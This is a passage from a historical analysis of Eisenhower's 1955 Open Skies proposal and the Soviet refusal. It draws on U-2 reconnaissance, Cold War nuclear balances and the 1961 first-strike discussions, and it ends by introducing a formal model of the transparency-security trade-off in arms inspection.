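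The task force also outlined what the United States would need to see. To warn of an attack on the American mainland, it listed bomber bases, missile launching sites, submarine bases, nuclear weapons stores, and the factories that made bombers, missiles and nuclear weapons. For attacks on American forces abroad, it added forward airfields, stockpiles and the transport system that supported them. The members also wanted protection against the secret growth of Soviet military power, a much broader aim than warning of an attack. They proposed considering electronic and other sensors, although Eisenhower had offered only photography.

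In these papers, "intelligence targets" are places to watch, and the agencies had a good reason to watch them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, observers could keep track of a rival's bombers and missiles only if they had located all of them at the outset and could be sure that nobody was building more in secret, and aerial photographs were essential for that.

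Good warning of an attack starts with a map of every base it might come from. An air force needs the same map to plan a counterforce strike, which aims to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. Open Skies photographs would also have shown bomber crews the landmarks and air defences along their route. American planners badly needed such pictures in 1955. For the western Soviet Union, they still relied heavily on German air force photographs from the Second World War, and they had very little for the area east of the Urals.

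Information about targets would also have stayed useful longer than warning of an attack, because bombers could load and take off between inspections while the runway stayed where it was. A later American paper in the State Department records partly supports this point. According to the paper, Open Skies could have given timely warning of an attack by conventional ground or sea forces, but it makes no such claim for a nuclear attack from the air, which was what Eisenhower most feared.

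Observers on the ground could have filled some of the gap, and the Joint Chiefs included them in the detailed plan they submitted on 19 October. The plan would begin with a trial at six places in each country, including a bomber base, a submarine base and an army supply base, to test whether inspectors could report home quickly. Later stages would cover combat units, then other installations, and finally nuclear weapons stores, which observers could look at only from outside. The plan left out the plants that produced the weapons. At its full extent, the ground system alone would need 35,738 American servicemen. Within two weeks the Chiefs began to worry that this looked excessive and sent the plan back for cuts.

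Stassen's own version of 1 November would have put observers at 280 posts in the Soviet Union, used 20,000 to 30,000 inspectors, and cost $600 million to $700 million a year. According to Condit, Stassen wrote that the system would serve "certain limited but very important objectives of the United States". It would open the Soviet Union and other communist territory to inspection, keep track of forces capable of an atomic attack, and make it easier to reach agreements that held back Soviet long-range missiles. Soviet leaders would have noticed that the last aim suited the Americans much better than it suited them.

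Stassen wanted to combine Open Skies with modest cuts in conventional forces, to answer the Soviet complaint that the flights might speed up the arms race. The Joint Chiefs objected strongly because they wanted no reductions until an inspection system had been shown to work.

### The estimate of 1951

Four years before Geneva, the CIA studied which side would learn more from inspection. *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* considered what would happen if the two countries declared all their forces and weapons in stages and let each other check. It started from the fact that the Soviet Union knew far more about the United States than the reverse. It concluded that the first stages could be arranged so that the United States got the more valuable information, but that the danger of the Soviet Union getting more would grow as inspection moved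 on to more sensitive things.

Coe and Vaynman quote from the discussion behind these conclusions, in which the analysts expected each side to pick up "collateral" information, such as economic conditions, weapon quality, training standards and how well soldiers maintained their equipment. They thought the United States would gain relatively more of it because Soviet society was closed. They expected the opposite for atomic research, where detailed inspection would let the Soviet Union "gain heavily" because its own intelligence on the subject was limited at the time.

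The two findings are consistent because in each case the side that knew less had more to learn from inspection. A Soviet attaché in Washington could buy maps and read newspapers and congressional hearing records, while an American attaché in Moscow could do almost none of this. In atomic research, the Americans were ahead and kept their work secret, so inspectors could have learned more from visiting an American laboratory than a Soviet one.

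American intelligence did not regard inspection in general as an easy way to gather secrets. The analysts recommended that inspectors check the numbers, types and sizes of weapons but not their technical specifications or performance. They wanted to exclude research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons entirely. They admitted that the United States would lose some intelligence under such limits, and they doubted that the limits would hold in practice. They were convinced that Moscow would sign any such agreement in bad faith. When the CIA reviewed the estimate in 1954, its officials still saw a "grave danger" that the Soviet Union would turn an inspection system to its own advantage.

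Open Skies closely fits the 1951 advice, although nothing shows that the people who drafted the proposal had read the estimate. Aerial photographs can be used to count bombers and locate factories, but they can't show what is happening inside a laboratory. At the council meeting on 28 July, Stassen asked for a clear statement that the exchange did not include nuclear weapons design, and Eisenhower replied that of course it did not. The Joint Chiefs later excluded the weapons plants as well. The United States was therefore offering to trade the kind of information from which it expected to gain more than the Soviet Union, and withholding the kind from which it expected to gain less.

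### The U-2 and the balloons

The United States was also preparing to photograph the Soviet Union without its consent. On 24 November 1954 Eisenhower approved the construction of thirty U-2 aircraft at a cost of about $35 million. The U-2 could fly above 70,000 feet, where the Americans hoped Soviet fighters could not reach it. It came out of a study of surprise attack that Eisenhower had asked James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, headed the study's intelligence group and pressed for the aircraft. The CIA ran the programme with help from the Air Force.

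The U-2 first flew at the beginning of August 1955, about two weeks after the Geneva speech. It first crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Pilots had set out on 24 missions over Soviet territory by 1 May 1960, including the flight that Soviet missiles brought down that day.

The Air Force had cameras over the Soviet Union sooner. Crews for its Genetrix project released unmanned balloons from Norway, Scotland, West Germany and Turkey, and the winter winds carried them east with their cameras. Each balloon was to drop its camera package over the Pacific for an aircraft to catch. Eisenhower approved the operation on 27 December 1955, and the launches began on 10 January 1956.

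According to the CIA's history of the U-2 programme, by Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach, the crews launched 516 balloons and recovered 46 camera packages, of which 34 held useful photographs. The pictures still covered more than a million square miles of Soviet and Chinese territory. Moscow protested on 4 February 1956, and Eisenhower stopped the launches within days.

The United States was already photographing Soviet territory from the air without permission when it received Bulganin's letter of 1 February, which again declined to take part in aerial inspection. Eisenhower's letter of August 1956 defending "that kind of intelligence" came about a month after the first U-2 flights, which Soviet radar had tracked and the Soviet government had protested against. By then Soviet leaders had good reason to think that the Americans wanted the photographs whether or not there was an agreement.

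Analysts used the pictures for both purposes that Eisenhower and Khrushchev had argued about at the buffet. CIA analysts counted bombers and looked for missile sites to judge the size of the threat. Strategic Air Command used the pictures to find targets and keep its target list up to date. The same camera served both purposes, and film from the Open Skies flights would have served both too.

None of this shows that Open Skies was a cover for the U-2. Eisenhower had approved the U-2 eight months before Geneva, so he did not need Moscow's consent to get pictures. One could still argue that he made the offer to legalize the coming flights, since an agreement would have allowed the United States to photograph openly, at any altitude and without the risk of losing a pilot. But his proposal would also have required him to let Soviet aircraft fly over the United States, which the secret flights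 did not. If he had wanted only intelligence, he would have done better to say nothing about aerial photography and wait for the U-2.

Open Skies and the U-2 both grew out of the fear of surprise attack. Eisenhower, Dulles and Wilson knew about the U-2 when they discussed Open Skies, but nothing suggests that the Quantico panel did. A Soviet refusal would have been disappointing but bearable for the three men, because they had another way to observe the Soviet Union.

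### Did Eisenhower expect a refusal?

Popular accounts, including the History Channel's, report that Eisenhower later admitted he had known the Soviets would never accept. People usually quote a 1960s interview in which he is supposed to have said that he had been sure they would refuse but had thought the proposal a good move. If that was his whole view in July 1955, the offer was propaganda.

Eisenhower's recollection is weak evidence because he was speaking about ten years later. By then the Soviet government had repeatedly turned him down and had shot down one of his reconnaissance aircraft. Most people in his position would remember having expected the refusal. The records from 1955 give a different impression.

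On 28 July he told the National Security Council what had happened at the buffet, according to the State Department memorandum. In his version Khrushchev called the proposal impractical and primarily a propaganda move, and asked him to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead. Eisenhower answered that he would take the Soviet plan if the Soviets would take his. Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out". (The memorandum has nothing here about intelligence gathering, which is the main complaint in Bohlen's record of the same evening. Khrushchev may well have made both accusations.)

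The next day Khrushchev told a group that every conference had people who made proposals they knew the others would turn down. Eisenhower said to him, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev replied that he had not meant the president.

Eisenhower could have said the same thing even if he was certain of refusal, since he risked nothing by saying it. His comments to his own advisers are more revealing. He thought the two exchanges showed that the Soviet delegates were divided, and that some of them apparently took the suggestion seriously. He wanted to keep pressing it, even if that meant accepting some of the Soviet inspection proposals, and in October he did accept Bulganin's ground teams. It would have been strange to do this if he only wanted a refusal. He probably thought a refusal was likely but hoped Moscow would accept.

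Historians have disagreed about the offer as a whole. Condit describes it as a plan for preventing surprise attack without detailed inspection on the ground, which is more or less how Eisenhower described it. The main difficulty for this reading is that the government had prepared so little. Eisenhower spoke before his own study of inspection was complete, and the Joint Chiefs had to work out afterwards what a "complete blueprint" meant. The government also did not know how many aircraft it wanted to send, as it should have if it expected to start flying "very quickly".

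But officials did begin serious work after the speech. At the same council meeting, Dulles suggested sending Moscow a note with more details. When Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft dropping nuclear bombs on the United States during their "peaceful" reconnaissance, Dulles replied that the number of aircraft might be quite small.

Kenneth Osgood, in *Total Cold War* (2006), treats the proposal as part of Eisenhower's psychological warfare. The records offer plenty of support for this. Rockefeller's job was psychological strategy, and the Pentagon had already decided in January that disarmament talks were useful for exposing Moscow. In August Reuben Robertson, the deputy defence secretary, recommended the Joint Chiefs' outline to Stassen as a way to demonstrate to the world "the absolute sincerity" of the president's proposal, which suggests that winning over world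 opinion was a large part of the aim. Dulles was pleased that Geneva had put the Soviet Union on the defensive.

Dulles also told the council not to follow up the plan as if it were a "propaganda stunt", and not to reproach the Soviets for at least a month if they did not accept it. He probably advised this restraint not only because it could make for better propaganda, since he was speaking in a top secret meeting, where he also gave reasons why the flights might prevent a nuclear war.

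The third reading, the Soviet one, was that Open Skies was an intelligence scheme. This fits what Wilson and the intelligence agencies wanted in the weeks after the speech better than it fits Eisenhower's reasons for giving it. No record from before 21 July shows Eisenhower or Rockefeller arguing for the flights as a way to collect secrets, and the U-2 had already given Eisenhower another way to do so.

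Rostow described a proposal with several purposes, but its supporters wanted different things from it. Eisenhower mainly wanted protection against surprise attack and a test of Soviet intentions. Rockefeller and the Quantico panel thought an American initiative was worth having whether Moscow accepted it or not. Dulles was thinking about allies and bases, and Wilson about intelligence as well as warning. They could all support the proposal without agreeing on its purpose, which may be why nobody argued against it at the villa.

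### Inspections that Washington would not have accepted

Drawing on a 1988 study by Rose Gottemoeller, Coe and Vaynman write that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for the United States, confident that Moscow would object and so give up the "moral high ground".

The clearest cases come from later decades. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspection on each side's territory. A senior American official later said that the inspections were no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Officials privately worried that inspectors might learn about American warheads, and they decided that inspecting certain production plants would not be in the national interest.

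In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. When a treaty became likely and they had to think about Soviet inspectors in American plants, they narrowed their demand. The CIA even suggested having no on-site inspectors.

Some officials disliked proposing terms that the United States could not accept itself. In 1984 the office of the defence secretary supported unimpeded access to all military or government-owned facilities under a chemical weapons treaty. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department opposed it, and wrote that the United States should not "table proposals it cannot itself accept".

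The Pentagon's paper of January 1955 suggests that Open Skies might have been an earlier example, since defence officials then thought that disclosing American forces was dangerous. Knowland's alarm suggests that the Senate could have been difficult too. By the autumn, though, the Joint Chiefs had planned in some detail how Soviet observers would visit American bases and Soviet aircraft would photograph them, and the deputy defence secretary had endorsed the plan. On 7 December Wilson wrote that every step in arms control should enhance American security. Condit records that in the same letter he called for Open Skies to remain the first and central objective of disarmament policy.

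If Wilson meant both statements, he believed that the flights would make the United States more secure even with Soviet cameras overhead. The Soviet Union could already find most American bases on a map, so the United States had little to lose from Soviet photographs and a great deal to learn from its own. Washington could therefore probably have kept its offer, but this imbalance also gave Moscow a good reason to refuse.

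## Why was secrecy worth more to the weaker side?

Photographs of Soviet airfields would have been far more useful to American planners than photographs of American airfields would have been to Soviet planners, because the United States had many more nuclear weapons and aircraft to deliver them. The Soviet leaders could partly make up for having few weapons by hiding them. Secrecy also let them pretend to be stronger than they were and kept foreigners from seeing how poor and disorderly the country was. But secrecy had drawbacks, and the Americans did not attack when they learned in 1961 how weak the Soviet Union was.

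### The balance in 1955

The United States had about 2,400 nuclear warheads in 1955, according to figures its government later declassified. The usual outside estimate for the Soviet Union is about 200. The Soviet weapons were also less powerful. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018), a history of Khrushchev's nuclear policy that draws on Soviet archives, dates the first Soviet test of a proper hydrogen bomb to 22 November 1955, four months after Geneva. The United States had tested one in 1952.

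The difference in aircraft was even larger. Strategic Air Command had more than a thousand B-47 jet bombers and about two hundred of the older, longer-range B-36. A B-47 could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back on one load of fuel, but it could refuel in the air or use one of roughly a dozen overseas bases in places such as Britain, Morocco and Greenland.

The Soviet air force was only beginning to receive bombers built to attack the United States, and it probably had a few dozen at most. The best known, the M-4, which NATO called the Bison, had a range of about 8,000 kilometres (5,000 miles). That was too short to bomb most American cities and return, and the Soviet Union had no base in the Western Hemisphere. The air force also had hundreds of Tu-4s, copies of the wartime American B-29, but they could have reached the United States only on one-way flights.

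### Weapons that an enemy cannot find

A counterforce strike can destroy the enemy's weapons only if the attacker knows where they are. Suppose a country has 50 bombers, five at each of ten airfields. The attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any airfield it knows about, along with every bomber there.

If the attacker knows all ten airfields, five bombers will survive on average, and the chance that none will survive is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If the attacker knows only five of the airfields, the 25 bombers at the other five are safe, so the attacker cannot destroy the whole force. On average, 2.5 of the remaining bombers also survive, for a total of 27.5.

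Even with better bombs, an attacker would need to know where the airfields were. If the bombs raised the chance of destroying a known airfield to 99 per cent, an attacker who knew every airfield would have about a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 50 bombers, but one who knew only half the airfields would leave at least 25 bombers intact.

For a country with 1,000 bombers at 50 airfields, the same 90 per cent chance gives a very different result:

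| Force | Airfields the attacker knows | Bombers left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bombers at 10 airfields | 10 | 5 | 35% |
| 50 bombers at 10 airfields | 5 | 27.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 bombers at 50 airfields | 50 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 bombers at 50 airfields | 25 | 550 | 0 |

The larger country saves more bombers by hiding half its airfields, but it hardly needs them. It could show the attacker everything and still expect to have a hundred left, enough to destroy the attacker's main cities. The smaller country may need secrecy to have any bombers left at all. (The calculation leaves out warning. Bombers that take off in time survive even if the enemy knows where their airfield is, so a country with reliable radar and alert crews would need secrecy less.)

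At least one American commander made the connection that Soviet leaders had reason to fear, between finding Soviet weapons and striking first. On 20 September 1961 General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told President Kennedy that if a general atomic war was inevitable, the United States should strike first, "presumably after locating the essential Soviet nuclear targets". The record is in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*. In the same short conversation, Power complained that the United States had usable photographs of only 10 per cent of the Soviet Union, a figure two other generals at the meeting disputed, and asked for the U-2 flights to resume.

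Khrushchev describes the same worry in his memoirs, extracted in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*. He feared that an enemy could destroy the first Soviet intercontinental missile, the Semyorka, before it left the ground. Its launching pad looked like "a huge tabletop", and reconnaissance planes or satellites could easily find it. Khrushchev had worked in coal mines and supervised the building of the Moscow Metro, so he suggested hiding the missiles in covered shafts. His engineers told him this would not work.

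Khrushchev dictated this in retirement, and it concerns missiles that did not exist in July 1955. Voice-print analysis authenticated the tapes, according to Time's *Khrushchev's Last Testament*, but his biographer Edward Crankshaw thought they were valuable mainly for the state of mind they revealed, not for their facts. His state of mind is the more useful evidence of what he feared.

American officials reached a similar conclusion about Soviet motives in 1963, in the secret paper for the arms control agency that Coe and Vaynman quote. They ranked military vulnerability first among Soviet concerns because access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information and presumably improve capabilities for a counter-force strike". This American judgement, made eight years after Geneva, cannot settle what Khrushchev thought in 1955. But the officials were conceding that American inspection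 could endanger the Soviet Union, and they had little reason to say so in a secret paper unless they believed it.

### Weapons that an enemy cannot count

A government that hides its weapons can also exaggerate their number. In July 1955, the month of the Geneva summit, the Soviet air force displayed its new Bison bombers at the Aviation Day show at Tushino airfield in Moscow. According to the usual account, ten flew past the stands, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers thought they had seen 28. Western analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have 800 by 1960.

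The belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States became known as the bomber gap. A year after the air show, a U-2 photographed 30 Bisons at one airfield near Leningrad. Analysts multiplied the figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases, not knowing that the other bases had none. In November 1957 American intelligence predicted 150 to 250 heavy bombers by 1958 and more than 600 by the mid-1960s. Soviet factories built only 93 Bisons before production ended in 1963, and most of those served as tankers or patrol aircraft.

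The photograph from Leningrad made the mistake worse, because analysts had an accurate count for one base and had to guess the rest. If American aircraft had been free to photograph all the bases, as Eisenhower proposed, analysts would have seen that the others were empty. Open Skies would therefore have made this kind of exaggeration very difficult.

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite in 1957, Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force as well. *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy* (Gallagher and Southard, 1960), a CIA study of his public statements and interviews, quotes his claims that the Soviet Union had "outstripped" the United States and could deliver a hydrogen weapon anywhere on the globe. In the summer of 1958, Khrushchev told Mao Zedong that "we also hold America by the throat". But according to Craig and Radchenko,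 the first ICBMs did not enter service until the winter of 1959–60, and then there were only about a dozen. Khrushchev knew this was too few to destroy the United States completely, because his General Staff had told him that would take three hundred.

He also used secrecy to make this small force look safer than it was. In January 1960 he told the Supreme Soviet that no surprise attack could destroy every Soviet missile site, because the sites had duplicates and the country could strike back "from reserve positions". With a dozen missiles, he can't have had many in reserve. American aircraft with free access to the whole country would soon have shown how much of his claim was true.

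Khrushchev had some reason to think that such threats worked. In November 1956, during the British, French and Israeli attack on Egypt, the Soviet government warned Britain and France that a more powerful state could use modern weapons against them. The attack failed, and Khrushchev credited the warning. Craig and Radchenko think it failed for reasons unrelated to him, but his belief that the threat had worked would have made secrecy seem valuable.

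None of this explains much about the evening of 21 July 1955. The Soviet Union had no ICBMs then, and the earliest nuclear threat by Khrushchev that Craig and Radchenko describe is one he made to an Iranian delegation in January 1956. The flypast shows that the air force, at least, already wanted to look stronger than it was. But the wish to bluff better explains Moscow's refusals in later years, when Khrushchev had come to depend on bluffing.

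### Poverty, disorder and control at home

Besides weapons, Soviet leaders had a lagging economy to hide. After visiting the United States in 1959, Khrushchev understood how far it had to go to catch up. That December he proposed cutting the armed forces by 1 to 1.5 million men, partly to free money for the economy. Foreign inspectors driving between control posts would have seen the housing, roads and shops, and even aerial photographs would have shown a good deal.

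Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei, in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, describes the disorder in Soviet air defence on 1 May 1960. When crews tracked the American aircraft, their commanders found one fighter pilot at a bus stop. They sent him up in an unarmed plane, without a pressure suit, to ram the intruder, and he missed. The missile crews hit the U-2 with their first missile but did not realize it. They kept firing and killed a Soviet pilot whose aircraft was still using the identification code for April. A general in Sverdlovsk counted fourteen missiles. The head of air defence then made up a story with two missiles and a heroic pilot, and reported it to Nikita Khrushchev.

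Anyone who knew all this, American or Soviet, would have had a lower opinion of Soviet air defences, and the party carefully controlled what its own people knew. In 1953 *Look* magazine, which any American could buy, published an article on what a hydrogen bomb would do. Moscow turned the article into a top secret document for twenty-three party and government leaders. When a rocket exploded in October 1960 and killed dozens of people, including the commander of the missile forces, the Soviet government announced that he had died in a plane crash.

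The wish to keep control at home is a better reason for refusing inspectors on the ground than for refusing aerial photography. Inspectors can talk to people, and according to the 1963 paper by American officials, the Soviet leaders objected to any foreign authority on their territory. Aerial photographs would have gone to analysts in Washington, and most Soviet citizens would never have heard of them. The American government could have published the photographs, though, and Rockefeller's specialists in psychological strategy would probably have suggested it.

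### What Khrushchev's son remembered

The most direct evidence that the Soviet Union refused out of weakness comes from the same article by Sergei Khrushchev. He writes that Western leaders took his father's answer to mean that the country was hiding something very dangerous, when the secret was that "they had nothing to hide". He says his father feared that Western leaders would be drawn into a nuclear attack once they discovered how weak the country was.

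Nikita Khrushchev came home from Geneva with a yellow brochure about Open Skies that Eisenhower had given him. The first of its photographs, all taken from six miles up, showed a whole city, and the last showed a man in a courtyard reading a newspaper. Khrushchev admired the pictures, and according to his son Sergei, then twenty, they convinced him that he must not allow American aircraft over his country.

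Sergei Khrushchev had access to his father, but he published this account decades later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Although he remembers holding the brochure, he gives fear of a nuclear strike as his father's motive without quoting him. The explanation also suits a loyal son, because it makes the refusal look prudent. He may well be right, but the claim needs support from another source.

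Nikita Khrushchev's statements at the time provide some of that support. In May 1955, two months before Geneva, he remarked that "the war has been merely postponed", according to Craig and Radchenko. In January 1959 he publicly warned Americans who thought the Soviet Union had only a few ICBMs not to use "this propitious moment for starting a war". He was describing the danger his son mentions, that an enemy that knows it is ahead may attack while it still can. The missile memoirs fit too, although they are more about the safety of particular weapons than the temptation to start a war.

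In another article, for American Heritage, Sergei recalls that people around him thought Eisenhower's election meant the United States had decided to fight, since otherwise it would not need a general. He also describes a ring of anti-aircraft guns around Moscow, with open crates of shells beside them. These memories make the fear of attack more believable, but they come from the same witness.

There is also evidence against him. Gallagher and Southard found that in the spring of 1957 Khrushchev denied believing that the United States was preparing for war, and that in the autumn of 1958 he told an American visitor, "under your system the United States can't start a war". They warn that Khrushchev calculated his public statements for political effect. But Craig and Radchenko report that in July 1956 he had similarly remarked that there was no danger of military conflict and that Americans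 talked about war out of fear.

The dates may reconcile most of this conflicting evidence. Craig and Radchenko argue that Khrushchev's thinking changed late in 1955, around the time of the hydrogen bomb test, when Soviet leaders began to accept that a nuclear war would destroy both sides. If so, when he refused Open Skies in July, he still thought a major war likely and had very little to deter one with. Fear of attack is therefore a plausible reason for the first refusal, but a weaker one for the refusals after 1956.

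Wounded pride may also have mattered. After the first U-2 flights, Khrushchev was reluctant to complain because he imagined the Americans laughing at Soviet "impotence". He did not mention the flights when he stayed with Eisenhower at Camp David in 1959. Sergei says his father refused to please the Americans by begging them "not to peer into his bedroom".

### Why the same flights were worth more to one side

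Open Skies would have given each country the same rights, but the Soviet Union would have learned much less because it could already read about American weapons in published sources. Khrushchev recalls in his memoirs that his engineers rejected his idea for missile shafts. A year or more later, his son read in an American journal that the United States was replacing its launching pads with silos to protect its missiles, and Khrushchev ordered his own people to start digging.

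Suppose each side has 50 bombers at ten airfields, as in the earlier calculation, and Moscow already knows nine of the American airfields from maps and newspapers, while Washington knows five of the Soviet ones. Mutual flights would reveal the rest. If a known airfield has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, its owner would lose an average of 4.5 more bombers in a war for each airfield the flights revealed. The flights would therefore raise expected losses by 4.5 bombers for the United States and 22.5 for the Soviet Union.

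The real inequality was greater because the two sides had unequal forces. American planners had more than a thousand bombers to send to any airfield they found. Even with a perfect map of every base in the United States, Soviet planners would not have had enough aircraft to attack them all by surprise. They would also have needed to strike American bases in Britain, Morocco and elsewhere, which Eisenhower's offer did not cover.

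The flights could still have been useful to Moscow. Soviet leaders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 and had good reason to want the reassurance of a pilot's report that American bombers were parked on their runways. But they could get some of that reassurance from their embassy and the American press, without letting anyone photograph Soviet airfields.

### What secrecy cost

American officials who could not count Soviet weapons often assumed the worst. After the 1955 air show, the US Air Force pressed for faster production of its new long-range bomber, the B-52. The Soviet government had wanted to look strong, and the United States responded by arming against a bomber force that did not exist. The United States eventually built nearly 750 B-52s and more than 2,000 B-47s, and its bomber fleet peaked at over 2,500 aircraft.

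The same thing happened with missiles. In September 1961, most American intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers, but the head of Air Force intelligence insisted that it had about 50 and would have about 250 by mid-1963. General Power argued that since the photographed part of the country contained 20 launching pads, the rest might contain many times more. Similar reasoning had led from 30 Bisons near Leningrad to the belief in a bomber gap. This argument was hard to disprove while much of the country remained unphotographed.

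The American build-up also had causes other than Soviet secrecy. The Air Force had concluded from the Second World War that money was better spent on bombers than on air defence, and it would have asked for more bombers anyway. The B-47 was in service before the air show. Eisenhower never quite believed in the bomber gap. The Kennedy administration deployed about a thousand ICBMs even after it knew that the United States was ahead, so mistaken estimates cannot explain that deployment.

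If the Americans had counted the Bisons in 1955, Congress would have heard a weaker case for more B-52s, and Khrushchev might have faced a smaller American force in 1961. Until then, though, he would have had only a handful of bombers, at airfields the Americans knew. A government that feared an attack soon could reasonably choose the immediate protection of secrecy, even if it expected to face a larger American force later as a result.

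### The exposure of 1961

American reconnaissance eventually revealed much of what Khrushchev had refused to show. On 6 December 1959 a British pilot flew a U-2 over the bomber base at Engels and the aircraft factory at Kuybyshev, where the Air Force thought the missing Bisons might be, and found no sign of them. Satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. By the following summer, analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs.

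On 21 September 1961 the American intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers, to between 10 and 25, including an allowance for sites they had not found. They wrote that Soviet ICBMs could still threaten a number of American cities but were only a limited threat to American nuclear forces. Europe was in more danger, since the Soviet Union also had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles.

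Khrushchev had feared this situation, if his son is right. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was weak, and the two countries were in a crisis. In June Khrushchev had demanded a German peace treaty that would change the status of West Berlin, and in August the East German government had begun building the Wall.

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on temporary assignment to Kennedy's national security staff, proposed planning for a nuclear first strike. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, dated 5 September, Kaysen (1961) objected to the existing American war plan, SIOP-62, because it would have killed more than half of the Soviet population if the full force took part. He wanted an alternative in case fighting over Berlin went badly for the West. It would hit only the weapons that could reach the United States and kill as few Soviet civilians as possible.

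Kaysen counted 88 aiming points: 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases where they would stop on the way to the United States, and 16 points at ICBM sites. Strikes on the staging bases could wait about an hour, which left 62 points for the first raid. Twenty-one bombers could hit two points each and another 20 could hit one each, so 41 would be enough. Kaysen expected to lose a quarter of the force on the way, so he planned for 55. He thought the first raid might kill between half a million and a million Soviet people.

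Such a plan depended on the kind of information that Open Skies would have supplied. Kaysen wrote that it would require "up-to-date, complete information about the target system", which he did not have. He assumed there were at most eight ICBM sites, of which the United States could target only four at the time. Two weeks later the agencies listed five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of which they had not suspected before the latest photographs.

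This resembles the calculation in which the attacker knows only half of the airfields. The bombers might have destroyed everything they aimed at and still missed several missile sites. Kaysen estimated that if even a few megatons reached American cities, 5 to 13 million people would die, because a small number of large weapons could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. In his table of Soviet forces, each ICBM carried seven megatons. The few missiles Moscow had hidden could therefore have made the attack a disaster for the United States.

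Kennedy took the paper seriously enough to ask his generals whether a limited first strike was feasible. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, reports that General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied on 11 October, defending SIOP-62 and in effect rejecting a smaller strike. He did not object to striking first, since American war plans already included that option if a Soviet attack seemed imminent.

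There had been other discussions of a first strike. According to The American Prospect (1994), the American military had been preparing plans for one since 1957, and Kennedy received an assessment of them in July 1961. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently believed that the United States would have enough missiles to carry one out successfully in late 1963. The magazine printed a record of the briefing, but it qualifies its claims about these leaders' beliefs with "apparently" and "perhaps", and Kaysen's own paper is firmer evidence.

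The American government used its new knowledge to put political pressure on Moscow. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told an audience of businessmen in a speech approved by Kennedy that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable as to force us to accept at face value" Soviet claims about missiles. He said American retaliation would be so powerful that any enemy who provoked it would be destroying himself. He did not reveal how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but Khrushchev could easily work out that the Americans knew.

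The speech weakened a bluff Khrushchev had been using since 1957, though it did not force him to give way over Berlin, because he had dropped his deadline four days earlier. In 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach the United States. Historians often give the exposed weakness of his ICBM force as one of his reasons.

### What American restraint proves

The events of 1961 count against the simplest version of the fear that Sergei Khrushchev described. American leaders learned that the Soviet Union was weak, and some thought about how to use this in a war, but they did not start one. The deputy defence secretary warned the Soviet Union in his speech, which a government planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to do.

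But Soviet troops never defeated Western forces near Berlin, the case for which Kaysen wrote his plan, so nobody found out what Kennedy would have done. The exposure was also incomplete, because the Americans knew roughly how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had but not where all of them were. Kennedy may have held back because he did not want a nuclear war under any conditions, or partly because he could not be sure of destroying every missile. If the second reason mattered, the remaining secrecy was still protecting the Soviet Union.

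The Soviet Union was also much harder to disarm in 1961 than in 1955. By 1961 it had several hundred medium bombers that could reach the United States from staging bases, as well as missile submarines and the missiles aimed at Europe. In July 1955 it had about 200 warheads and no ICBMs. Full exposure then would have shown the Americans a force they had a far better chance of destroying in a single strike.

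Eisenhower was probably not tempted to start a preventive war. His secret national security policy statement of January 1955 rejected the idea. Showing the statement to Khrushchev at Geneva might have reassured him, but the exchange Eisenhower offered did not include it.

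## When does fear of spying rule out an inspection agreement?

The Soviet government refused Eisenhower's proposed flights in 1955, accepted free inspection in Antarctica in 1959, and in 1987 agreed to let American inspectors watch the exit of one of its missile plants. Any account that attributes the refusal to fear of spying must also explain why that fear did not prevent the two later agreements. Coe and Vaynman argue that access which proves a state is keeping an agreement can also give the inspecting side a military advantage, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. States can agree to inspection when this advantage is small, but not when it is large, even if an agreement would leave both of them better off.

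A mathematical model of the argument shows how large an advantage is too large and produces a few results that are hard to guess without it.

### The two states and their choices

The model has two states: the "inspected state", which could build new weapons, and the "inspector", which wants to prevent this. The inspected state is called that even if it never allows an inspection. The two are dividing something both want, such as influence over a region. The whole of it is worth 1 in each period, and both states value a benefit in the next period at δ times the same benefit now. If δ is 0.9, the total value of what they divide, now and in the future, is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

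In each period the inspector either starts a conflict or offers a division. Conflict can mean an invasion, air strikes, help for a coup, sanctions or an arms build-up. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike because all are costly ways for the inspector to preserve its relative power. If the inspector makes an offer, the inspected state chooses whether to be open or closed to inspection and then accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection also leads to conflict.

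After accepting, the inspected state chooses whether to spend an amount k on arming. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, in which case both sides immediately learn of the new weapons. If it fails, the state can try again in the next period. The inspector may detect a failed attempt through unilateral monitoring, and access makes detection more likely.

Each state also expects a certain value from conflict. New weapons raise this value for the inspected state and lower it for the inspector. Openness can do the reverse, because inspectors may recruit agents or note where bombers are parked, which would help their government fight more effectively. The collateral information in the aerial photographs Eisenhower proposed would have had this effect.

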